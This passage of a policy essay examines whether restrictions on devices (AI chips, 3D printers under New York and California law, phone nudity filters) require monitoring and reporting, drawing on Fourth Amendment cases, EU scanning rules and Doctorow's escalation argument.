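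Apple's idea of waiting for several matches would greatly reduce false reports in the invented example. If the 2 billion daily checks are spread equally among 100 million people, each person's laptop runs 7,300 checks a year and produces an average of 0.0073 false alarms. If laptops report only after three alarms in a year, and the errors are independent, they would wrongly report about six people a year instead of about 730,000.

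A classifier's errors about AI use would often recur for the same person. A toxicology student asks about poisons every week, and a classifier that misjudges one question will probably misjudge the next. Requiring a threshold number of flags before the device reports someone would therefore protect people whose laptops made a random mistake, but not people whose ordinary work resembles a crime.

### A search that finds only contraband

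Michael Adler's *Cyberspace, General Searches, and Digital Contraband* (1996) describes a hypothetical search that makes no errors. The government sends a program to every computer connected to the internet. The program reads each hard drive, looks for files that are illegal to possess, and tells the authorities only if it finds one. Innocent people don't lose any time or files, and officials learn nothing about them.

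The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so the legal question is whether this kind of reporting is a search. Adler noted that the Supreme Court's reasoning about drugs suggested it might not be.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Court wrote that a trained dog's sniff of a suitcase at an airport was not a search, because nobody opened the suitcase and the sniff revealed only whether it contained narcotics. The police still lost the case because they had held the suitcase for 90 minutes. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, which a federal agent then tested. The Court held that a chemical test showing only whether a powder is cocaine does not invade any legitimate privacy interest. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied this reasoning to a dog that sniffed a car while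 an officer wrote the driver a warning for speeding. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to possess contraband, so a sniff that reveals only contraband does not invade any privacy that the law protects.

Adler's program fits this reasoning well, since it reveals only contraband. But a dog smells the air outside a closed bag, while the program must run inside the computer and read everything. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that attaching a tracker to a car was a search because the police had physically intruded on the owner's property. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it held for a similar reason that bringing a drug dog onto the porch of a house was a search. A court could decide that putting a program on a home computer is at least as intrusive. In the earlier drug cases, the authorities also already had some reason to deal with the suitcase, parcel or car, whereas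 Adler's program needs no reason to examine anyone.

The reasoning in *Place* also depends on accuracy. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and cited tests in which dogs had given false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time. If 92% of the laptops' alarms are wrong, as in the example above, most of them reveal lawful activity, and the reasoning in *Place* does not cover them.

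For AI, the argument also requires something to be contraband. A government might ban possession of a particular model, perhaps over free speech objections, and software could then look for the model's file. But a request for help with a computer program is not contraband, and whether it is unlawful may depend on what the person plans to do. A device that reports such requests will report some lawful ones, however well it works.

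### Duties to report and duties to look

Under section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, an online company that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to NCMEC. The section explicitly does not require companies to monitor their users or look for violations, though most large companies do search for abuse material.

The Fourth Amendment is a large part of the reason. It restricts the government, so a company that searches its own servers by choice does not need a warrant. If a law forced companies to search, courts could treat them as agents of the government. Searching without a warrant might then be unconstitutional, and prosecutors might lose the evidence. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court decided that NCMEC itself is part of the government, or at least its agent.

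In *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning* (Lawfare, 2020), Paul Rosenzweig writes that when a message matches a list of prohibited content, software on a personal device could just block it, also notify the service provider, or notify the police directly. The police would prefer the last option, but he doubts that anyone would voluntarily choose such an app. If the government made the app mandatory, it could no longer rely on the user's consent to justify the search. A government-controlled list would also let officials define what people may say.

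Apple's human reviewer mattered legally because federal appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software matched but no employee looked at. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that they do, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had decided otherwise. If an employee has already seen the picture, the police usually learn nothing new by looking at it. A laptop that reported straight to the police would remove the employee's review.

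The European Union reaches a similar position by ordinary legislation. Article 8 of its Digital Services Act of 2022 prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for illegal activity. Article 18 requires hosting companies to inform the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The EU's Court of Justice has applied the ban on general monitoring strictly. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), it rejected an order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, partly because of the customers' rights to data protection and freedom of information. Courts can still order a company to remove specific content they have found illegal.

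The European ban protects only online intermediaries, so it does not cover a company that just makes laptops. The EU could also create an exception by passing a new regulation, whereas Congress cannot change the Fourth Amendment by statute. European judges would still check whether a law requiring laptops to report complied with the EU's charter of rights, which protects private life and personal data.

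### The EU's unfinished regulation

The EU has been arguing about such an exception since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse, often called Chat Control. The proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones. Companies would in practice have had to scan encrypted messages on the user's device. In November 2025 the EU's member governments dropped the explicit duty to scan from their version, according to an account that Tsai quotes, though opponents said that it still pressured companies to scan "voluntarily".

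Interim EU rules let companies choose to scan unencrypted messages. The rules lapsed in April 2026, but the EU reinstated them in July and extended them until 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). According to anoni.net, they end on April 3 of that year and expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent regulation too, which should also exclude scanning on the device, although this could change before the final text.

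EU governments and the European Parliament have not agreed on how far voluntary scanning may go. Talks at the end of September ended without a deal on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). According to anoni.net's summary of a German diplomatic cable of November 18, at least nine governments want companies to be able to search for known images, new images and adults grooming children. The Parliament would allow searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance by a judge. In late November, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) described talk of bypassing the Parliament's negotiating team.

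On December 1, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 security and privacy scientists opposed indiscriminate scanning. Breyer has long campaigned against the regulation. The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on December 2. That afternoon, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that important points were still open and that the talks were supposed to finish on December 8.

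### Where a chip is

Reporting a chip's location, rather than what it computes, has come closest to being legally required for AI hardware. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers ship them there through other countries. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require chip exports to have a mechanism for detecting such smuggling. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a mechanism that reveals illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be software, hardware or physical inspection.

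The toughest option is for each chip to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a bill co-sponsored by Congressman Bill Foster "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking.

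The check works like the ones in Ansari's survey, with servers at known places, called landmarks, timing the chip's replies:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip that should be in Singapore but is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, cannot answer a landmark in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. Its owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting its secret key and answering from somewhere else.

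*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges this kind of check, combined with physical inspections, to be the most robust and feasible method. It would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but CSET also finds significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One limit is precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not that it has moved to a neighbouring warehouse.

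CSET wants a single body to know where every chip should be, even after resales, and to check that it is there. If this depended on owners reporting missing chips, a smuggler who owned one would not report it. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Nvidia introduced its location software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. The software became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It uses server data and signal delays to estimate whether chips are at authorised sites, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. Nvidia says the software cannot shut chips down remotely.

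On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, but gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, and customers use it to prove their chips' identity and location in Commerce Department audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, notes that Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls and that its chief executive was about to appear before Congress.

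The Chip Security Act is still a bill. Senators want to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

These checks intrude little on individuals, because a data-centre chip stays in a rack. A laptop travels with its owner, so the same check would record the owner's trips to a clinic or a protest, at least to within 20 miles.

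### Reporting a single fact

An exporter's regulator only needs to know whether a chip is within the permitted area. The simplest way to limit the report to that is for the landmark operator to work out the chip's location and tell the regulator yes or no. The operator still knows the location, though, and a court could ask for it.

A device could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an authority that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy* (Ernstberger et al., 2024) presents proofs that let a person show they are within a region without disclosing where in it they are. Such a proof shows that the calculation was done correctly, but not that the input is true, so a person who enters false coordinates gets a valid proof of a false claim. A chip would have to start from data it can't forge, such as replies timed and signed by servers at known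 locations.

An authority that can choose its questions can also work out a device's approximate location from a series of yes-or-no answers. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. If each answer halves the area where the device could be, twenty answers narrow it to about 142 square kilometres, roughly the size of a small city. A law that lets a device report only whether it is within the permitted area therefore also has to fix that area and limit how often anyone can ask.

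For AI use, the device might report a single fact, such as "this laptop ran no forbidden model this month". It would need to check every model it loads, but it could keep only a yes or no and discard everything else. An accurate report would reveal almost nothing about someone who obeys the rule. False alarms would still occur, and it would still be difficult to define "forbidden" in terms that a device can check.

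The designer also has to decide what a missing message means. If laptops send a message only after a violation, an owner can break the rule offline and block the message later. If every laptop must send a monthly message, the authority can notice when one is blocked, but messages will also be missing from laptops that are broken, lost or unused. The authority would then have to treat all of those owners as suspects or accept that it may miss violators among them.

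## Blocking rules for 3D printers and phones

In 2026 New York and California passed laws to make 3D printers, which build objects from digital designs, refuse to print guns and gun parts. A printer under such a law has to check every job its owner gives it, much as a laptop that restricts AI would. Many phones already check pictures in this way to protect children from nude images.

### What New York passed

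New York's rules are part of the state budget, which the governor signed on May 27, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The budget bill, the New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C* (2026), makes it illegal to sell or deliver a 3D printer that lacks "blocking technology". A printer with this technology must not start any job until an algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers (the body of a gun, which houses the firing mechanism), other major components, and devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law also covers machines that carve an object out of a solid block.

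Under this definition, a printer that cannot complete the check must refuse every print, whether the object is a vase or a pistol. By contrast, Apple's Macs in 2020 skipped the certificate check if they could not reach the server.

The legislature left the technical standard to others, on this schedule:

1. Two state agencies and the state university convene a working group of experts within 90 days, which means by late August 2026.
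2. The group recommends standards within a year of convening.
3. The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services issues rules within nine months of receiving the recommendations.
4. The sales ban begins one year after the rules.

If everyone takes the full time allowed, the ban begins around May 2029. If the working group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, there will be no rules and no ban until it decides otherwise.

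The division may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers. It has to prevent anyone else from accessing the library, which would be useful to people who want to print guns.

The ban applies to selling and delivering printers, not to owning them. Someone who bought a printer in 2025 can keep using it, but the text has no exemption for second-hand sales, so the owner apparently could not sell it in the state once the ban begins. Only buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence are exempt, and they must first write to the attorney general for permission to buy an unblocked printer. The attorney general learns who these buyers are from their letters, without the printer having to report anything.

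### California's wait for a standard

California's Assembly Bill 2047 became much weaker before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 26. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state would at first have certified detection algorithms itself. By June, manufacturers were to vouch for their own printers. In August, legislators made the whole requirement depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards.

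The final text of California's AB 2047 (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Department of Justice to check every quarter, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If ASTM has published one that shows blocking is technologically feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own minimum requirements. A year later, a ban takes effect on selling 3D printers that do not check each file for firearms and machine-gun conversion devices.

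If the department finds a suitable standard in July 2027, the ban will begin by July 2030. If one doesn't appear until June 2029, the ban could begin as late as the middle of 2032. If there is still no standard on July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never begin.

Owners can keep and use their existing printers, which the headline of *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes as exempt. The June version also let people resell printers they had bought before the rules took effect, but the final text omits this exception. It prohibits any "transfer for consideration" of an unblocked printer, so an owner could give an old printer away but apparently not sell it. The department can add exceptions, and resale would be an obvious one.

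The June version would also have made it a misdemeanour to disable the blocking technology with intent to manufacture firearms, but the final law contains no such offence. The amendments did, however, extend the bill to industrial machines, as Fabbaloo reports in the full headline of *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*. The June version exempted printers made and sold only for aerospace, medical and engineering companies, whereas the final text exempts only those used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry.

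### What the laws leave open

Neither law requires or forbids a printer to store designs, send them anywhere or notify anyone when it refuses a job. The people who write the standards must therefore decide whether printers log and report.

Regulators have considerable discretion. New York defines the detection algorithm as "a software service", which could run on the printer, on the owner's computer or on a company's server. California's final text does not define the algorithm, but it allows the Department of Justice to add requirements to ASTM's standard if they promote the law's purposes. The department might read this as permission to require a log, or equally to require that the printer discard every result.

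The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of the bill's June version, describes two methods that standard-setters would have had to consider. In the first, the printer's firmware (its built-in software) checks the instructions it receives and rejects forbidden ones. In the second, the printer accepts jobs from only one authorised program on the owner's computer, and that program checks them. Neither method needs to keep a design or send it to anyone after the decision.

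The states don't need owners' data to enforce the sales bans either. An inspector can buy a printer in a shop, send it both gun files and harmless files, and see which ones it blocks, much as testers do with alcohol interlocks. This shows whether the blocking works when the printer is sold, but not whether the owner later replaces the software.

### The case for blocking

Supporters first point to the spread of "ghost guns", homemade weapons without serial numbers, which police find hard to trace. According to a federal report cited in *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026), the number of privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and submitted to the authorities rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The report didn't specify how many came from 3D printers, and people also assemble such guns from kits.

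Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California bill's author, told the Judiciary Committee that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, according to Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored the bill. That is an elevenfold increase, but her statement gives no starting number, so it is hard to tell how large the problem had become. She also cited a police raid in Santa Rosa that found three 3D printers and 167 firearms, 150 of them with obliterated serial numbers. The obliterated numbers make the raid weaker evidence of home printing, because those guns must once have had serial numbers, and guns printed at home generally don't.

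There is a stronger argument than these figures for putting the rule in the printer. Eleven states already generally prohibit printed guns, but a person can break those laws alone at home with a machine that costs a few hundred dollars. Everytown worries that children and convicted felons, who cannot legally buy a gun, can make one this way. A printer that blocks the job prevents the gun from being made, without anyone having to search the house.

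Physna, an Ohio firm, develops geometric search, which compares an object's shape, dimensions and structure with those of objects in a library. Julian Chultarsky, who works there, told Lieb that the method is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem." Physna would benefit from a law requiring such software, and its claim is more convincing for designs that closely resemble known ones than for designs altered to evade the search.

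### The case against

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has made the most detailed technical case against both laws. A program called a slicer divides a design into layers and turns it into a long list of movements, such as going from one point to another while pushing out plastic. In EFF's example, a simple rectangular part with some holes became a list of 173,490 lines. A typical printer follows this list without any representation of the finished object.

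To recognise a gun part, the printer would have to reconstruct the shape from those movements and compare it with a library. EFF argues that many printers have far too little computing power and storage for this. Manufacturers would then have to upload every job to a server, or make the printer accept only files that their own slicer had approved and cryptographically signed. With this second restriction, owners couldn't use independent slicers, and a manufacturer could use it to sell them its own materials.

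EFF also expects the blocking to fail. Someone can change a design slightly, split it into pieces, or print an incomplete part and finish it by hand. Software can recognise a banknote because it has one specific design, but countless shapes can work as a gun part. EFF notes that only the first person to evade the check needs any skill, because others can download the altered design. Blocking would therefore work best against people who print well-known files unchanged, and only if the library kept up with new ones. It could still stop some teenagers, but it would do little to stop an organised seller of guns, who could also build a printer from ordinary components.

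Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work."

The software will also refuse some lawful jobs. Rory Mir of EFF gives the example of an S-shaped wall hook, which can look like a part that makes a gun fire automatically. If the software wrongly refused one job in 1,000, a hobbyist who prints 300 objects a year would lose about one every three years. A workshop that makes toy guns and film props might have jobs refused every week. If the printer also reported refusals, the same errors could lead police to visit a hobbyist over a lawful print.

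### Is it surveillance?

Mir (2026) writes in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* that New York has mandated printers with "surveillance and censorship". "Censorship" is a fair, if hostile, description of software that refuses to print certain designs. Whether "surveillance" is also accurate depends on where the check takes place and what happens to the result.

When a printer checks each design internally and discards the result once it has decided whether to print, nobody can later learn from the printer what its owner tried to make. If one of two identical printers is given a vase and the other a pistol frame, an hour later both will have stored and sent the same data. Owners may resent having software examine their private designs, but surveillance is the wrong word for this kind of check, because no person has watched anything or can do so later.

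The word fits a check that runs on a server, because every design, lawful or not, is sent outside the user's home. The company that runs the server can keep the designs or may have to hand them to a court. Mir also warns that uploads could expose artists' unpublished work and companies' trade secrets.

The locked slicer could check designs on the owner's computer or on the manufacturer's server. Ordinary computers are powerful enough to compare shapes, and the slicer already has the original design, so it doesn't need to reconstruct anything. If it checks on the owner's computer, it could download the same updates as every other copy and send nothing back. But if the slicer holds the secret key that signs approved files, a skilled owner may be able to extract the key and sign a gun file. The manufacturer could prevent this by keeping the key on its server. It would then have to decide whether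 to check designs there too, since a server that signs files without seeing them would also sign a gun file.

New York's library may also lead officials to favor comparing designs on a server. The division must keep the gun files confidential, so manufacturers can't copy them onto every printer. They could distribute mathematical descriptions of the shapes instead, but a cautious official might still prefer the server for all comparisons.

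EFF was more precise in April, when it wrote that New York's bill contained no safeguards against the most surveillance-heavy ways of scanning. That criticism also applies to the final law, and Mir is right that the working group has no obligation to protect consumers. The law permits surveillance without requiring it, and the state could prohibit it with a short rule that checks must run on the owner's equipment and that nothing may keep or transmit the design or the result.

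Such a rule might make blocking less effective or more expensive. Judging by EFF's technical argument, many cheap printers would be unable to check their own files, which would leave the locked slicer as the main option. The working group will have to weigh these drawbacks, and in California ASTM may settle much of the question before the Department of Justice starts writing.

### Apple's warnings for children

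Phones offer better evidence of how such systems develop, because some of these systems have been in use on phones for years. In August 2021, alongside its plan to report known abuse images, Apple announced a separate feature for children's accounts in its Messages app. Software on the phone would examine pictures a child received or was about to send. If one appeared sexually explicit, the phone would blur it or interrupt the sending, warn the child and offer advice, but the child could still choose to view or send it.

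For children under 13, parents could also choose to receive a notice if the child went ahead. The phone would alert the child to this beforehand. The notice was a report to a parent, not to Apple or the police.

Critics objected mainly to the notice. In an open letter that August, civil society groups warned that the adult in charge of a family account might be abusive, and that a notice could put gay and transgender children with hostile parents at particular risk. A false match could also put children at risk by triggering a notice about a picture that contained no nudity.

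Apple removed the notice before releasing the feature in the United States in December 2021. The blurring and the warning remained, and a child who wanted help could message a trusted adult. Apple says it does not learn when the software detects nudity, and the detection does not give it access to the pictures.

Apple then expanded the restriction, but for several years it did not bring back the automatic report to parents. In 2023 the company extended the feature to videos and other ways of sharing pictures, and turned it on by default for children under 13. In 2025 it added FaceTime video calls, which the phone can pause when it detects nudity.

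In late 2024 Apple began offering a different kind of report, which lets children in Australia report a nude picture to the company. If the child chooses this, the phone prepares a report with the picture, the messages just before and after it, and both people's contact details. Apple can then act against the sender and may inform the police. The detection software prompts the child, but the child decides whether anything leaves the phone. The report is therefore much closer to an ordinary complaint than to the notice that Apple abandoned, although the sender has no say in it.

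### Google's warnings and phones that refuse outright

Google announced a similar feature for its Messages app in October 2024. It blurs pictures that may contain nudity and asks users to confirm before they view or send one. The feature is off by default for adults and on for users under 18. Parents control the setting for supervised children, and other teenagers can turn it off themselves. Google says detection happens on the phone and the company receives neither the pictures nor the results.

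The feature relies on SafetyCore, a component that Google installed on many Android phones without clearly telling their owners. Some people who discovered it in early 2025 suspected that Google was scanning their photos. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, replied that SafetyCore classifies content for apps on the phone and does not report it to Google or anyone else. They also regretted that the component was not open source, so owners had to rely on Google's description or on people able to analyse the software.

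Apple's and Google's warnings are weak restrictions because most users can dismiss them. The HMD Fuse, a children's phone that went on sale in Britain in August 2025, has stricter software from the British company SafeToNet. The software is meant to stop the phone from taking, displaying, sending or saving nude images in any app, and the child cannot remove it. According to the companies, it works on the phone without an internet connection and collects no personal data.

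The HMD Fuse also lets parents follow its location. It therefore reports where the child is, but not which pictures it has blocked. The parents chose both functions when they bought the phone, and neither depends on the other.

### Britain's plan for blocking by default

British ministers want protection of this kind on ordinary phones. In its December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls, the government said it would work with technology companies to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. The *Financial Times* reported that month that the Home Office wanted phones to block nudity unless the user had proved they were an adult, for example with an identity document or a biometric check. Officials had considered making this compulsory for devices sold in Britain, but had decided for the time being to encourage Apple and Google to do it instead.

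Unlike a children's phone, a phone that blocks by default needs a way for adults to turn the blocking off. The picture check can remain on the phone, but a company may check the user's age by examining a passport or a face. If the company keeps the result, it has a record of who asked to remove the block. That record reveals little about any one person if nearly every adult verifies their age when setting up a phone, but being on it is sensitive if only one adult in 50 does so, and only to see nude images.

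A designer could reduce this problem by having people prove their age for several purposes at once, or by using a proof that shows only that someone is over 18. Neither would require the phone to record or report a picture.

### The cases side by side

The table sets these cases beside three from earlier sections. "Sends" refers to information about what the user did or tried to do.

| Case | Refuses | Records | Sends |
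|---|---|---|---|
| New York's printer law | Yes, from about 2029 if feasible | Left open | Left open |
| California's printer law | Yes, if ASTM publishes a suitable standard | Left open | Left open |
| Apple's nudity warnings, as announced | Blurs, but the child can continue | None described | Notice to parents of children under 13, if they chose it |
| Apple's nudity warnings, as released | Blurs, but the child can continue | None described | Nothing automatic |
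| Google's nudity warnings | Blurs, but most users can continue | None described | No, according to Google |
| HMD Fuse image blocking | Yes | No personal data, according to the companies | No, according to the companies |
| Britain's plan, December 2025 | Yes, until the user proves they are an adult | Not settled | Not settled; the age check may reveal who removed the block |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Slows mining by about half | None described | None described |
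| Apple's certificate checks on Macs | Yes, unless the owner overrides it | Stores answers briefly | Yes, identifies the developer to Apple |
| Alcohol interlock | Yes | Yes | Yes, when a service centre passes on the log |

The phone features that companies have released still only restrict what users can do, as Nvidia's limiter did while it lasted. Apple even dropped a report it had planned. The certificate checks sent information because of how Apple kept them up to date, and regulators designed the interlock from the start to supervise convicted offenders.

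The phone features are an easy test, though, because most of them interrupt a child who may welcome the warning, and no prosecutor depends on them for evidence. Nvidia could also tolerate some evasion. The printer laws are the closest match to a limit on AI, because they apply to general-purpose machines and are meant to stop people who may be determined to break the law. No printer has had to comply with either law yet.

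## Does restriction have to lead to monitoring and reporting?

The phone features on sale and the new printer laws restrict people without requiring a log or a report, but none of them has yet met determined resistance. Critics of device-level limits expect such resistance to push governments into watching people's machines as well as locking them. Their escalation argument goes:

1. Some uses of AI on personal devices must be prevented, and only the device can prevent them.
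2. A person who has the device at home can remove the lock.
3. An authority can find out that someone has removed the lock only by observing the device.
4. A state that cares enough to impose the lock will not tolerate people removing it undetected.
5. So the state will add monitoring and reporting.

All four premises have exceptions, many for everyday misuse such as fraud and far fewer for a catastrophe that a single person could cause.

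### Doctorow and the spyware problem

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, gave the classic version of the argument in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference in December 2011. He began with copy protection. Early software publishers sold floppy disks with deliberate defects, or supplied a plug-in key called a dongle, and the program would not run unless it detected the defect or the dongle. An expert would remove the check and share the altered program, which anyone could then copy. Publishers later encrypted songs and films so that only an approved player could unlock them. They then had to stop people from saving the unlocked file, finding the key inside the player, and telling others how to do it. A 1996 copyright treaty led to laws against all of this, but people went on copying. Doctorow compares lawmakers to the woman in the nursery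 rhyme who swallows a spider to catch a fly, then a bird to catch the spider.

Doctorow argues that a legislature can ban hands-free phones from cars and the cars still work as cars, but nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones a law forbids. The nearest thing is an ordinary computer with extra software that prevents its owner from seeing or stopping certain processes. He concludes that "all attempts at controlling PCs will converge on rootkits", which are programs that take deep control of a machine and hide themselves.

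Doctorow's examples support only part of the escalation argument. Sony put a hidden program on 6 million music CDs that detected and blocked attempts to read the sound files. Nintendo's 3DS games console checked its firmware for alterations and permanently disabled itself if it found any. Both companies took control of a machine away from its owner, but Doctorow does not describe either product as reporting the owner to anyone. He makes a good case that a lock needs protection from the device's owner, but it takes further argument to show that the lock must also send reports.

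### Stopping a model before it reaches the device

A government may be able to keep dangerous models from reaching most people's machines. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment. To use one, a person would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can cover all of these. Banned models would still circulate underground, alongside stolen credit cards and illegal drugs, but ordinary companies and most individuals would not look for them there.

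A government could also impose such a ban in time. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, a government therefore has some months before anyone can download a model that matches it, and probably longer before such a model fits on a laptop.

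However, a ban on hosting does not affect copies that people already have, and American law does not bind foreign hosts. MacCarthy regards offshore companies and customers as the real enforcement problem and hopes for an agreement with China, but that is uncertain. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

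Export controls have a similar weakness. Khawam thinks they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, and a file that anyone can copy is a poor chokepoint. Controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026). Lawfare reports that the day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's two most capable models in June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

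Upstream bans might even make the device more important. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who lose access to supervised services will move to offshore providers and private machines, which have hardly any oversight. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would rather leave open weights available and build attestation and limits on computation into the chips. Gomes therefore uses the failure of one kind of restriction to argue for "compliance monitoring at the point of compute", which largely fits the escalation argument.

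MacCarthy is probably right about most people, since few will search the dark web for a banned model. Only a lock on the device could still stop those who do, or those who downloaded the model before the ban. But people willing to get a model from an illegal source are also more likely than most to try to break the lock. A government that already bans hosting would therefore gain less from locking laptops than the number of remaining users suggests.

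In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, sets a standard for when a government may block a model's release. He would require clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of shifting access elsewhere. He does not apply this standard to device locks, but they should have to meet it too, because a lock on new laptops could shift forbidden uses to old ones.

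### Locks that owners cannot easily remove

The copy protection in Doctorow's history mostly ran as software on ordinary computers, so the computer's owner could alter it. Tamper-resistant chips and expiring licences are much harder to defeat, and a chip can shut itself down without sending a report. If every attempt to break the lock disabled the chip, the state would not need to know who had tried, and the escalation argument would fail at its second premise.

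Real hardware is not that reliable. In 2025 Riot Games, which makes the online shooter *Valorant*, discovered a flaw in motherboards from several major manufacturers. The boards have a component that should stop plug-in devices from reading and changing the computer's memory without permission. Mohamed, who works on Riot's defences against cheating, explains that the firmware reported this protection as active to the operating system when it had not fully started. For a moment during startup, a cheater's device could insert code and hide it. Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock all published security advisories. A lock with this kind of flaw appears to work instead of leaving a dead chip, so neither the manufacturer nor the state learns that it has failed until somebody finds the flaw.

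Hardware can still make evasion expensive. Riot's Koskinas writes in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* that some cheating equipment costs $6,000. Riot can ban a computer by the identity of its security chip, but a cheater can replace a removable chip in ten minutes for $5, so Riot requires suspicious accounts to use a chip built into the processor. Few people who want a forbidden answer on impulse would spend thousands of dollars to get it, but a well-funded group would, or it would buy an older computer without the lock. The second premise is therefore true of some owners, and how many depends on the price of evasion.

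### Finding lawbreakers without watching their machines

Police find many illegal items without a device to report them. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) considers how a government could confiscate guns without knowing who owned them. The government could search every home, rely on informers, or accept that many people would not comply. A government that banned certain uses of AI at home would have the same options, and could also seize computers while investigating other crimes.

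The police have had some success with such methods in related cases. By December 2025, according to Gomes, the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips. But someone who alters a laptop at home ships nothing across a border, so there are no shipping papers to check.

*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (The Counterfactual, 2026) describes a case closer to the harm that worries governments most. In January 2026, police and the FBI raided an illegal biological laboratory in a Las Vegas house after a tip. The man behind it had also run a laboratory in Reedley, California, which the authorities had found three years earlier. They had known since then about possible connections to Las Vegas. An informant can therefore expose a dangerous project without any surveillance of computers. But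 this tip came three years after the first leads, and it came because the project needed refrigerators and equipment that people could see.

A person's actions can also expose them. One of Riot's detection methods uses only data about how people play, taken from the company's own servers. Similarly, a company under attack can examine the malware on its own network without access to the attacker's laptop. This may lead investigators to the attacker, but only after the attack has begun.

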